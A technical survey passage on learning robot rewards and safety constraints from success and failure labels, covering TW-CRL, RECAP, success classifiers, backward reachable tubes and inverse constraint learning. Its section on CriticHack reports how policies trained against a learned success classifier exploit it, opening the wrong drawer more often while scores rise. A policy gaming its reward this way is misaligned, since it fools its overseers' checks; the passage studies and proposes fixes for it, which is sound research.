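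*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be written as a reward on states and actions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of requiring that the agent always be able to return to the start, which typically can't be expressed this way. A rule against ever entering a trap state is similar because it also concerns what the agent could still do. But someone who can identify the trap states can add them to the failure set and treat them like any other forbidden state.

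Scobee and Sastry (2019) argue in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a rule against hitting pedestrians is more natural as a hard constraint than as a penalty. They infer from demonstrations which actions to remove from the model. When outcomes are certain, they also remove any action that leads to a state with no permitted actions, and repeat this until no such actions remain.

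## Spreading a trajectory's label over its states

A success or failure label applies to a whole run, but a dense reward needs a number for each state. Deciding how much each step contributed to the outcome is the credit-assignment problem. If a robot drives well for a minute and clips a bystander in the last second, marking every state in that run as bad may teach it to avoid states it must pass through to succeed.

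Most of the evidence about which states in a failed run caused the failure comes from other runs. Suppose a learner assigns +1 to every state in a successful run and −1 to every state in a failed one, then fits a function to these labels by least squares. The best fit at each state is the average of its labels. A doorway on the route of 40 successful runs and 10 failed ones gets 0.6, while a spot beside the bystander that only failed runs visited gets −1. But the average also depends on how many failures the collectors chose to record. If they had recorded 160 failed runs through the doorway instead of 10, its score would be −0.6, even though the doorway would be no more dangerous.

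Prabhakar and Billard use overlap between runs in a way that depends less on these counts. They learn a safety function $h$ that should be high at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, by solving

$$\min_{h,\,\xi}\ \|h\| + C\sum_j \xi_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_i) \ge r_s, \qquad h(x_j) \le r_f + \xi_j,\quad \xi_j \ge 0.$$

The points $x_i$ come from successful runs and the points $x_j$ from failed ones. The slack $\xi_j$ lets a point from a failed run escape its bad label at a price of $C$ per unit. If a successful run with a score of 0.5 passes through the same place as a failed run with a score of −0.5, the solver has to pay for one unit of slack there. Where no successful run has been, it can leave the bad label in place. (A further constraint limits how quickly $h$ may fall along a successful run.)

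In their simulation of a point moving past an obstacle, the region with negative $h$ matched the obstacle, even though the failed runs stopped at its edge. The function also rated a patch of open space as less safe, because some states there appeared only in failed runs. This is a basic limit of using overlap, since the data can't show that a harmless area is safe if every run through it happens to fail later.

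### Weighting states by time

Time-Weighted Contrastive Reward Learning (TW-CRL) gives larger labels to states that appear later in a trajectory. Li and colleagues reason that the later a state appears in a failed run, the more likely the agent is to be trapped already, and the later a state appears in a successful run, the more likely it is to be a goal state.

The 2025 preprint assumes that every failed run ends in a trap state. The AAAI 2026 version instead treats the last state of a failed run as a proxy for a trap, and broadens the definition of a trap to include states that only a strong enough policy can escape. The algorithm is the same in both versions.

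The weight comes from a simple model. Suppose the agent starts outside the trap and has the same probability $k$ of falling in at every step. The probability that it is trapped by step $t$ is then $1-(1-k)^t$. If we know that it was trapped by the last step $T$, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{trapped at } t \mid \text{trapped at } T) = \frac{1-(1-k)^t}{1-(1-k)^T}.$$

Li and colleagues want the risk to grow during the run, so they replace $k$ with

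$$f(t,T) = \frac{e^{\alpha t}-1}{e^{\alpha T}-1},$$

which rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A larger $\alpha$ concentrates the risk near the end. They then drop the denominator, on the grounds that it is close to 1 when $T$ is large, which leaves

$$w(t) = 1-\big(1-f(t,T)\big)^t.$$

A state at step $t$ gets the label $+w(t)$ if its run succeeded and $-w(t)$ if it failed. A neural network $r_\phi$ learns to predict these labels by minimising the mean squared error

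$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{successes}}\sum_t \big(r_\phi(s_t)-w(t)\big)^2 + \sum_{\text{failures}}\sum_t \big(r_\phi(s_t)+w(t)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $N$ is the total number of states.

The method first fits the reward to successful demonstrations alone and trains a policy on it with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy then attempts the task, and the method adds each run to the dataset with a success or failure label, refits the reward, and repeats the process.

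This splits credit assignment between the reward and TD3. The reward only has to identify the trap. If a robot pushes an object off the table, for example, the last states of the run show the object on the floor and get labels near −1. TD3's value estimates then propagate the penalty back to the push.

### Problems with the derivation

The formula for $w(t)$ doesn't follow from the model. The step from $k$ to $f(t,T)$ treats the risk at step $t$ as if it had applied at every earlier step too, although the whole point of $f$ is that the earlier risk was lower. The probability of having escaped the trap so far is the product of the separate survival probabilities, so the correct expression is

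$$P(\text{trapped at } t) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1-f(i,T)\big).$$

No denominator is needed here, because $f(T,T)=1$ means that the agent is certain to be trapped by the end. In the formula of Li and colleagues, by contrast, the denominator is far from 1 whenever $f$ is small, so dropping it makes a large difference. With $T=10$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the three versions give:

| Step | TW-CRL weight $w(t)$ | Same formula with the denominator kept | Product of survival probabilities |
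|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halfway through the run, the method's weight is more than twice the probability that the model implies, so we should treat $w(t)$ as a rule of thumb, not as the probability that the agent was trapped. The method can still be useful, because any weight that rises from 0 to 1 makes late states count more, and users have to tune $\alpha$ for each task anyway.

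With the settings Li and colleagues list, the weight also rises much more steeply than in this small example. For the mazes, $\alpha=2$ and $T=300$, so the weight is 0.52 three steps before the end, 0.09 four steps before and 0.01 five steps before. All but the last few states therefore have labels close to 0. For the simulated ant and standing humanoid, $\alpha=0.1$ and $T=1000$, and the weight passes one half 72 steps before the end.

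Steep weights leave the early part of a failed run almost unpunished, which is what we want if that part was good. They also let the agent find its own route, since the reward hardly differs between states in the middle of a run. However, they make it harder for successful runs to correct the label of a state that a failed run wrongly marked as bad.

If a robot runs out of time two metres from its goal, its last state is labelled −1, as if it were a trap. A successful run that passed through the same state well before its end gives it a label of almost 0, so the average of the two visits is about −0.5. Under constant labels of +1 and −1, the average would be 0. The AAAI version explicitly counts any run that doesn't reach the goal within the time limit as a failure, so this can happen whenever a policy is merely slow.

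The balance between successes and failures matters here too. If $N_+$ visits to a state come from successful runs and $N_-$ from failed ones, with average weights $w_+$ and $w_-$, the best fit is

$$r_\phi(s) = \frac{N_+w_+ - N_-w_-}{N_+ + N_-}.$$

Unequal numbers of visits from successful and failed runs can change the sign of the learned reward, although the preprint's appendix argues that they change only its scale. If both average weights are 0.5, the reward is 0 when the numbers of visits are equal but −0.4 when failures outnumber successes nine to one. So early in training, when most new runs fail, the learned reward is likely to be too low in states that both kinds of run visit.

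### What the TW-CRL experiments measured

Li and colleagues tested the method in eight simulated environments with five training runs each. They compared it with six other methods, most of which learn from successful or imperfect demonstrations. The exception, SASR, adjusts rewards according to how often similar states led to success, so it also uses failures. The table shows the average final return and its standard deviation:

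| Environment | TW-CRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| U-Maze | 273 ± 1 | 208 ± 18 |
| TrapMaze-v1 | 253 ± 9 | 196 ± 33 |
| TrapMaze-v2 | 201 ± 7 | 114 ± 50 |
| Mountain car | 94.2 ± 0.1 | 94.0 ± 0.1 |
| Standing humanoid (thousands) | 144.7 ± 1.1 | 135.4 ± 3.4 |
| Ant (hundreds) | 24.3 ± 0.1 | 18.7 ± 1.4 |
| PandaReach | −6.0 ± 0.6 | −6.0 ± 2.3 |
| PandaPush | −34.9 ± 6.6 | −76.1 ± 14.6 |

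The two TrapMaze environments are the most relevant because they contain traps that an agent can never leave. The learner started with 35 successful demonstrations in each. The first maze also has a shortcut through a gap in a wall, which the TW-CRL agent explored although no demonstration had used it. Some of the advantage in that maze may therefore come from a faster route rather than from avoiding traps. The second maze has no shortcut, and the advantage there is larger.

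In PandaReach, where a robot arm only has to move its tip to a target, maximum-entropy inference matched TW-CRL using only successful demonstrations, though its results varied more between runs. This makes sense because reaching for a point offers few ways to get irreversibly stuck. In PandaPush, where the arm can knock the object off the table, TW-CRL did much better. The task was easier than the usual version, since the object always started in the same place and there were only 12 possible goals. The policy also began by copying the demonstrations.

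Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method in the two TrapMaze environments. Replacing the time-weighted labels with constant labels of +1 and −1 slowed learning and lowered final returns, especially in the second maze. Using only the successes or only the failures also slowed learning and slightly lowered returns, but both versions beat TD3 without demonstrations. So the time weighting and the failures both seem to help.

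The main results for TrapMaze-v1 give SASR a return of 196.28 ± 32.89, and the preprint's appendix gives the same figure for plain TD3, so one of the two is presumably a copying mistake. This matters because SASR is the only baseline in the comparison that learns from failures.

More importantly for a reach-avoid objective, the comparison measures returns, not how often the agent enters a trap. An agent could earn a high average return by reaching the goal quickly in most runs and falling into a trap in the rest. The agent also learns about traps by falling into them during training. This is harmless in a simulated maze, but a telepresence robot trained this way would have to hit people before it learned to avoid them.

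### Learning a value function from outcomes

Another approach is to predict the outcome from each state and look for the moment when the prediction gets worse. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) used a procedure called RECAP to train π∗0.6 on its own successes and failures. π∗0.6 is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence released the first version of this work, *π∗0.6* (2025), in November, before the 2026 conference version.

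People label each run as a success or failure, and the label determines the reward at every step:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful run,}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed run,}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

From any moment in a successful run, the sum of the remaining rewards is minus the number of steps left. In a failed run it also includes the large penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$. A neural network learns to predict this sum from the camera images and the instruction, using all the recorded runs. It outputs probabilities for 201 ranges of values, and their average is the value estimate $V$. The advantage of the actions taken over the next $N$ steps is

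$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. It measures whether things went better or worse than the network expected.

For example, a robot with 100 steps left, a 10% chance of failure and a failure penalty of 1,000 has a value of −200. If it works normally for ten steps, its value rises to −190, but the penalties for those steps cancel the gain, so its advantage is 0. If it instead makes a mistake during those steps that raises the chance of failure to 80%, its value falls to −890 and its advantage is −700. Later actions that neither repair the damage nor add to it again have an advantage of 0. Advantages therefore place the blame on the mistake, whereas the time-weighted labels place it on the end of the run, no matter when the mistake happened.

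Both successful and failed runs can contain a mix of good and bad steps, so a run's label may not fit every step. Amin and colleagues show a failed run in which the robot opens a refrigerator and then tips over a water filter. The estimated value drops at the robot's mistakes rather than throughout the run. They also show a successful laundry run in which an arm swings up and crumples a shirt the robot has already folded. Those actions get a negative advantage even though the robot recovers.

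The policy then trains on all the recorded actions, each accompanied by the text "Advantage: positive" if its estimated advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When the robot is working, the policy always gets the positive text. Human operators can take over during a run to correct the robot, and the system treats their corrections as positive without checking the value function.

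The tests involved making espresso, assembling cardboard boxes and folding laundry, and each attempt took 5 to 15 minutes. On the two hardest tasks, espresso and mixed laundry, adding data from the robot's own attempts more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains come from more data, human corrections and outcome labels together. In a T-shirt test without corrections, successes per hour still rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts each. In another test, the original policy often folded shirts incorrectly from one starting position. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

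The value function is an imperfect guide to where a run went wrong. It predicts what will happen under the policies that produced the data, whereas the reach-avoid value function describes the best possible outcome. A state from which a better robot could easily recover will get a low value if the recorded robots usually failed there. The network also has to generalise from similar moments in different runs. If it could identify a failed run from an irrelevant detail such as the lighting, it could predict failure from the first frame, and the value would not drop at the mistake. Amin and colleagues guard against this overfitting by also training the network on a small amount of image and text data from the web.

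The objective also applies the same penalty to every kind of failure. In box assembly, the robot failed mostly by running out of time. A single penalty is acceptable when the worst outcome is a crushed box, but a robot working around people would need a separate signal for collisions.

Physical Intelligence's next model relies more on people to locate mistakes. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model on demonstrations and robot attempts of very mixed quality, including failures. Annotators scored the quality of each run from 1 to 5 and roughly marked the segments that contained mistakes. During training, the model receives these labels and the run's length as text. When deployed, it always receives a quality score of 5 and a label indicating no mistake.

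π0.7 performed about as well as the separate π∗0.6 models that RECAP had trained for individual tasks, and it completed more mixed laundry and boxes per hour. Removing the quality information made it worse on all of these tasks, as did removing the data from robots' own attempts. Marking mistakes by hand therefore seems to be a workable alternative to inferring them, at least for a company that can pay for the annotation. But π0.7 also learned from runs that the π∗0.6 models had produced, so it inherited some of what the outcome-trained value function had already achieved.

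### Learning what success looks like

All of these methods need someone to judge each new run, though a classifier that recognises success could do this automatically. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways to check robot behaviour and finds that cheaper, faster and more frequent judgements generally give less information about whether the robot did the task. Human verdicts closely reflect the intended task but are expensive. Learned classifiers can score every frame of every run but can be wrong in situations they weren't trained on.

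The simplest training data for a classifier is a set of successful outcomes, such as pictures of an open door. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) showed how to learn an objective from examples of goal states, without full demonstrations. Someone can provide these examples without knowing how to do the task with the robot, for instance by opening the door by hand and photographing it.

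These examples leave an important ambiguity. Let $e=1$ mean that the task is solved. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, use Bayes' rule to write the probability that a state $s$ solves the task as

$$p(e=1 \mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid e=1)\; p_U(e=1)}{p_U(s)},$$

where $p_U$ describes the states that the user visited. Success examples show how often each state appears among the successes, but not how often the user visited it overall, which is the denominator.

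Failures need to be recorded because success rates can't be calculated from successes alone. Suppose a user gripped an object by its handle in 40 successful demonstrations and by its rim in 10. If the user also failed 60 times with the handle and never with the rim, the success rate is 40% for the handle and 100% for the rim, although the handle would look like the better choice from the successes alone.

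Without failures, the learner has to make an assumption about the user, commonly that the user visited states as often as the robot did. Eysenbach and colleagues describe how this assumption can fail when a person puts objects away on shelves at eye level while the robot mostly works near the floor. High shelves are common in the examples and rare in the robot's own data, so the learner rates them as better, even if they are much harder for the robot to reach. Eysenbach and colleagues also derive a version of their method that optimizes for the worst-case assumption about the user.

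Most earlier methods first train a classifier to separate success examples from other states and then use its output as a reward. Eysenbach and colleagues skip the separate reward and train a classifier $C(s,a)$ to predict future success directly. Its odds, $Q = C/(1-C)$, satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(e=1 \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

The learner isn't given $p(e=1 \mid s)$, but it can train on the success examples instead. In simulated manipulation tasks, this worked much better than methods that learned a reward first. The learner learned to pick up a hammer and knock in a nail, which none of those methods managed.

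However, $Q$ measures the chance that the task is solved at a random future moment, with earlier moments more likely, rather than the probability of safe success. It is therefore higher when the robot solves the task early and keeps it solved. It also contains no failure set, and a picture of an open door looks the same whether or not the robot hit someone on the way to it. For a reach-avoid task, the learner would need a second classifier for unsafe states, or a state that records past collisions.

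### How a policy exploits a success classifier

A policy trained against a classifier finds behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the classifier mistakes for success. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured this with Robometer, a learned model that scores a robot's performance from eight video frames and a written instruction. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer. The researchers counted a "wrong-object failure" when the robot opened the upper drawer further and didn't complete the task.

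Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of runs and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's score raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised successes by 13.9 points and left wrong-object failures about the same. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same problem as Robometer.

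The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's record. Success also rose under both rewards, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the increase in wrong-object failures.

Checking the classifier's accuracy wouldn't have caught the problem either. A common measure is the probability that the classifier scores a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance. For Robometer, this was 0.85 on runs from the initial policy, but only 0.54 when the only failures counted were wrong-object failures. The overall figure was high because in most failures the robot accomplished little, and Robometer ranked successes above those about 91% of the time.

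Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises the reward $r$ while keeping the policy close to its starting point $\pi_0$, the best policy produces each run $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. As an illustration, suppose successes score 0.8, wrong-object failures 0.75 and other failures 0.2, and the initial shares are 17%, 14% and 69%. With $\beta=0.5$, the shares become 34%, 25% and 41%. Wrong-object failures increase even though they score lower than successes, because they mostly replace failures that score lower still.

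Whether training makes a bad outcome more common therefore depends on how it scores relative to the runs it can replace. In a second task, stacking a red cube next to a decoy, the initial policy chose a cube by its position, so correct and wrong stacks could directly replace each other. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements Robometer would make worse. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. Engineers can compare these scores before training if they know which bad outcome to look for, because the comparison needs only runs from the initial policy.

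Using a classifier to end the run makes the mistake harder to undo. Robometer's published training recipe stops an episode once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a set of drawer runs, 89% of wrong-object failures triggered this rule, but only 73% of successes did. Training with the full recipe again made both outcomes more common.

Labelling new runs is one defence. Under RECAP, a person would mark a run that opened the wrong drawer as a failure, and the next value function would be trained on that label. TW-CRL also refits its reward to the policy's latest runs. Both methods therefore need a reliable judge of the final outcome, which the classifier was supposed to replace.

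Luo and colleagues propose a fix that needs no new labels. They re-render the video with every object that the instruction doesn't mention put back in its original place, then score the new version, so opening the wrong drawer no longer counts as progress. With this reward, successes rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, close to the results with the simulator's record.

The repair works for reaching the right goal, but it could hide what a reach-avoid objective has to penalise. For example, if the robot opens the correct drawer but knocks over a vase on the way, the new video shows the vase still standing.

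## What success and failure labels can identify

It isn't obvious which states a learner should mark as bad, even when every outcome is judged correctly. A robot may have already hit a wall, be moving too fast to avoid one, or be standing safely in a place it can never leave. These situations belong to different sets of states, and labels on whole runs identify some sets much better than others.

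### Four sets of bad states

In the failure set, the unacceptable event has already happened, and in the rest of the backward reachable tube it has become inevitable. A trap state rules out reaching the target at all, while a state outside the reach-avoid set rules out only reaching it without failing first. If a run can continue after a collision, all four sets are different:

| State | Failure set | Tube | Trap state | Outside the reach-avoid set |
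|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot has hit a person but can still drive to the goal | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robot is too fast to stop before a wall, but the goal line comes first | No | Yes | No | No |
| Robot is parked outside the target with a dead battery | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robot could reach the goal only by pushing a person out of a doorway | No | No | No | Yes |

A learner that treats the whole tube as forbidden would therefore rule out the success of the robot that crosses the goal line before the wall.

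If a collision ends the run, pushing the person aside no longer gets the robot to its goal. The trap states are then exactly the states outside the reach-avoid set, provided the target and failure sets don't overlap, but the tube is still a different set.

Papers also use the terms differently. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) uses "backward reachable tube" to mean the reach-avoid set, which contains the good states rather than the bad ones.

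### A car approaching a wall

A car travelling at speed $v$ with a maximum deceleration of $a$ needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop. If it can't steer, it is in the tube whenever its distance $d$ from a wall satisfies

$$d \le \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 10 m/s, a collision is unavoidable within 10 metres of the wall if the deceleration is 5 m/s², and within 5 metres if it is 10 m/s².

Suppose the car with the weaker brakes approaches at 10 m/s and the driver starts braking only 6.4 metres from the wall. The car hits the wall at 6 m/s, which ends the run. The table classifies the states of this run for two possible tasks. In the first task, the car must stop within 3 metres of the wall without touching it. In the second, it only has to cross a line 4 metres before the wall.

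| Distance | Speed | Failure set | Tube | Outside the reach-avoid set if the car must stop | Outside the reach-avoid set if it must cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m/s | No | No | No | No |
| 10 m | 10 m/s | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6.4 m | 10 m/s | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 m | 7.5 m/s | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0 m | 6 m/s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Because the collision ends the run, the trap states for each task are the states outside its reach-avoid set. The recording is a success if the car only has to cross the line. If the car must stop, success became impossible about 1.2 seconds before the impact, although nothing visible happened at that moment.

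Better brakes change the classification again, because they change the tube but not the failure set. From 6.4 metres, the car that decelerates at 10 m/s² would stop 1.4 metres short of the wall and complete the stopping task.

### What safe demonstrations identify

Inverse constraint learning uses demonstrations that avoid forbidden states to try to infer which states those are, usually with the reward already known. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method generally recovers the backward reachable tube, which is the set of all states from which entering a forbidden state is unavoidable, rather than only the forbidden states themselves.

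They start with an expert who maximises some measure of performance while never entering the failure set, and ask what would change if the expert had to avoid the whole tube instead. Nothing would, for two reasons:

1. A policy that never enters the failure set can't enter the tube, because from there it would eventually enter the failure set.
2. A policy that never enters the tube can't enter the failure set, because the tube contains it.

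Both rules therefore permit the same policies and have the same best policies. Safe demonstrations can't show whether the expert was avoiding the wall or the larger region around it.

The theorem then shows which region the learner reports. The learner starts with no constraint and trains a policy that maximises reward plus randomness, so the policy has some chance of visiting every state. Next, it trains a classifier to tell the policy's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state the score

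$$c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ measures how often each of them visits the state. A state that the learner visits twice as often as the expert scores about 0.69, and a state that the expert never visits scores infinity. If the expert visits every state outside the tube, the states with infinite scores are exactly the tube.

This proof needs an exact solver, which finds the best policy and classifier without error, and full coverage, meaning that the expert visits every safe state. Qadri and colleagues get full coverage by assuming that the expert also acts as randomly as the constraint allows. Real experts don't, so Qadri and colleagues suggest pooling demonstrations from many tasks. Without full coverage, the classifier also gives an infinite score to safe states that no expert visited.

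The definition of the tube assumes the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust that always pushes towards the obstacle, so an expert who meets ordinary gusts can pass through the tube without colliding. The argument also assumes that the run lasts long enough for the inevitable collision to happen. If a car's run ends at the line 4 metres before the wall, the demonstration is safe even though the car passed through the tube.

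A similar argument, which Qadri and colleagues don't make, gives a different set for reach-avoid tasks. If actions have deterministic outcomes, every state on a successful run up to its arrival at the target belongs to the reach-avoid set, because the rest of the run shows how to succeed from there. If the successful runs cover the whole reach-avoid set, the states they never visit are exactly those outside it. Successful runs alone can therefore identify the states from which the task can be completed, but not why it can't be completed from the others.

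### The agile and the non-agile car

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car that must drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car moves forward at 0.6 units per second by default, and a disturbance can push it by up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version can change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction, and a non-agile version by up to 0.7. The same limits apply to how fast each car can turn. The agile car can therefore reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the disturbance can push it, even diagonally, while the non-agile car can reverse at only 0.1.

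For each version, the team collected expert demonstrations for about 200 pairs of start and goal positions. The experts were learned policies that were given the obstacle's position. The team ran an existing inverse constraint learning algorithm on the demonstrations without giving it that position. They also computed the true tubes on a grid of 8 million states.

The non-agile car had the larger tube, and the learned constraints looked similar to the true tubes for both cars. Qadri and colleagues also report accuracy scores averaged over three seeds. But they describe these scores as comparing the learned sets with the failure set, so the experimental support for the theorem comes mainly from the visual resemblance. They attribute the errors to gaps in coverage. They limited the number of tasks because the algorithm must train a full reinforcement learning policy for each one.

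The example of the agile car may also explain why the distinction between the tube and the failure set was easy to miss. The tube is barely larger than the failure set for a robot that can stop or turn almost instantly, and Qadri and colleagues say such robots are common in earlier work on constraint learning.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a learned constraint to label states as safe or unsafe, then trains a control barrier function on those labels to mark where a controller can keep the system safe. In a visual comparison on an inverted pendulum, these labels looked better than those of a rival method that generates unsafe examples by applying actions to the expert's states. When the expert's states lie close together, the rival method can label states right next to safe ones as unsafe.

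### Moving a constraint to another vehicle

A learned tube depends on the vehicle that produced the demonstrations. If an engineer takes a constraint learned from the car with a deceleration of 5 m/s² and applies it to the car with 10 m/s², the second car must stay more than 10 metres from the wall when travelling at 10 m/s, although 5 metres would be enough. The extra distance may make some tasks impossible.

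Moving the constraint in the opposite direction is less of a problem. A tube learned from the car with strong brakes covers only the last 5 metres at 10 m/s. A planner that looks far enough ahead will correctly compute that the weaker car must start braking before the 10-metre point to stay out of this region. But checking only whether the current state is forbidden would let the weaker car reach the 6-metre point at full speed, when it is too late to stop.

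Qadri and colleagues recognize that a constraint from a fully agile vehicle, whose tube equals the failure set, doesn't make a less agile vehicle overcautious, but they claim that a constraint from a moderately agile vehicle does. This contradicts their assumption that the less agile vehicle's tube contains the moderately agile vehicle's tube. Any policy that keeps the less agile vehicle safe must keep it out of the larger tube, and therefore out of the smaller one. The transferred constraint therefore doesn't exclude any safe policy.

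One proposed way to recover the failure set itself is to learn a constraint from each of several vehicles and keep only the states that every constraint forbids. For the two cars at 10 m/s, this leaves the last 5 metres before the wall, so the result approaches the wall only if some vehicle has very strong brakes. Slow demonstrations help more, because at 1 m/s the two tubes extend just 10 and 5 centimetres from the wall. Taking the intersection is also risky, since a dangerous state drops out if any learned constraint misses it.

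Another suggestion is to learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the vehicle's dynamics. If the constraint can depend only on position, for example, one slow visit marks that position as allowed at every speed. With enough slow visits, the learner recovers the wall, and a planner must then calculate how early each vehicle has to brake.

### What a failed run adds

Qadri and colleagues study only safe demonstrations. We can derive what failed runs add from the definitions of the sets, and the answer depends heavily on the label.

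If someone marks the moment of the violation, the state at that moment belongs to the failure set. For both cars the mark falls at the wall, however good their brakes are. An engineer can combine marked failures with a model of any vehicle to compute that vehicle's tube, so they transfer between vehicles in a way that a learned tube doesn't. The marks don't show when a crash became unavoidable, and they give no information about places where no run has failed.

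When a collision ends the run, the label "collision" is enough to identify the final state as the violation, but the label "failure" isn't, because it also covers timeouts.

A label on the whole trajectory is much weaker. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) defines a trajectory as unsafe if at least one segment of it is unsafe. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, show how little this reveals by dividing the space into $G$ cells, each of which is safe or unsafe. There are $2^G$ possible unsafe sets. Consider a run through 10 cells about which nothing is known:

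- If the run was safe, all 10 cells are safe, which rules out 99.9% of the possible sets.
- If the run was unsafe, at least one of the 10 cells is unsafe, which rules out only the sets that mark all 10 as safe, or 0.1%.

Successful runs can narrow down which cell on a failed run's path is unsafe. If the path crosses 10 cells and successful runs have shown that nine of them are safe, the remaining cell must be unsafe. This reasoning works for collisions but not for timeouts, where every cell on the path may be safe.

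Few datasets label individual moments as safe or unsafe. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) introduces a robot manipulation dataset with safety annotations at every step. Its creators built it because they knew of no other manipulation dataset with reliable safety labels for individual frames. They deliberately included many failures, and 88.6% of the trajectories contain at least one violation.

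Labelling a run at a few checkpoints takes less work than labelling every step, and still narrows down where the run failed. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) assumes that later actions can't undo a violation, so a run that was acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40 must have gone wrong between steps 21 and 40. If annotators could choose each checkpoint after seeing the previous answer, about 10 judgements would locate the violation in a run of 1,000 steps.

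TraCeS can also learn from a single label per run. It gives each step a factor $p_t$ between 0 and 1 and predicts

$$P(\text{no violation by step } T) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} p_t.$$

A neural network learns the factors by fitting this product to the labels. The method then uses $-\log p_t$ as the cost of each step in constrained reinforcement learning. A step that also appears in many acceptable runs tends to get a factor near 1 and therefore almost no cost.

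The labels constrain only the product of the factors. If a skid always comes just before a collision, the factors for the two events could be 0.1 and 1, 1 and 0.1, or about 0.32 each, and all fit the labels equally well. Low and colleagues therefore describe the learned costs as useful for control, not as a recovery of the true costs.

In the TraCeS tests, a violation meant that the accumulated hidden cost had exceeded a limit of 25, so it was not necessarily a single collision. The learned costs tended to peak near the step where the total crossed the limit. TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all eight tasks in the main comparison, while a simpler method with the same information exceeded 25 on five. But TraCeS needed about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs per task, which is practical in a simulator but much less so on a real robot. In a small test with human labels, 100 runs were enough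 for TraCeS to outperform two other methods.

*SafeMIL* (2025) tolerates some wrong labels, which arise when segments of undesirable trajectories show good behaviour. It compares large groups of segments rather than judging each one separately, because a group from undesirable trajectories should still have a higher average cost.

### Better paths that the expert rejected

Even without any failed runs, a learner can infer that some runs would have failed. If a demonstrator who wants the shortest path takes a detour, the shorter path must break some rule. Chou and colleagues base a method on this inference and assume the learner knows what the demonstrator is trying to minimize, because otherwise a detour could reflect either a preference or a rule.

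Their program samples paths that have a lower cost than the demonstration, obey the vehicle's dynamics and reach the same goal. Each of these paths must contain an unsafe state. An integer program then searches for unsafe sets that include no demonstrated cell and at least one cell from every sampled path. When the dynamics allow it, the program can identify a specific unsafe cell by changing a demonstration at only one point. If the changed path has a lower cost, the new point must be unsafe.

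A grid of 25 cells has about 33.5 million possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations reduced the number to 256, and also using the lower-cost paths that the demonstrator did not take reduced it to 3. No further task could distinguish these three, because no lower-cost path went through only one of the two cells still in doubt. When the cost is path length, a straight demonstration shows only that its own cells are safe, because there is no shorter path to reveal an unsafe one.

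Chou and colleagues call a cell "guaranteed unsafe" only if every consistent solution marks it as unsafe. They prove that such cells can lie only in the outer layer of the failure set, no deeper than the vehicle can travel in one step. A path that goes deeper has to cross this layer first, so the outer cell alone could explain the violation. Under their conditions on the grid, all the guaranteed cells belong to the true failure set, so they would give an inner estimate of it. An exact inverse constraint learner with full coverage would give an outer estimate, because it returns the tube, which contains the failure set.

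Human demonstrations are rarely optimal, so a path with a slightly lower cost than the demonstration may still be safe. For drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated paths with less than 90% of the demonstration's cost as certainly unsafe. They assumed that the probability of being unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0 as the cost rose from 90% to 100%. The errors were larger than in their other experiments.

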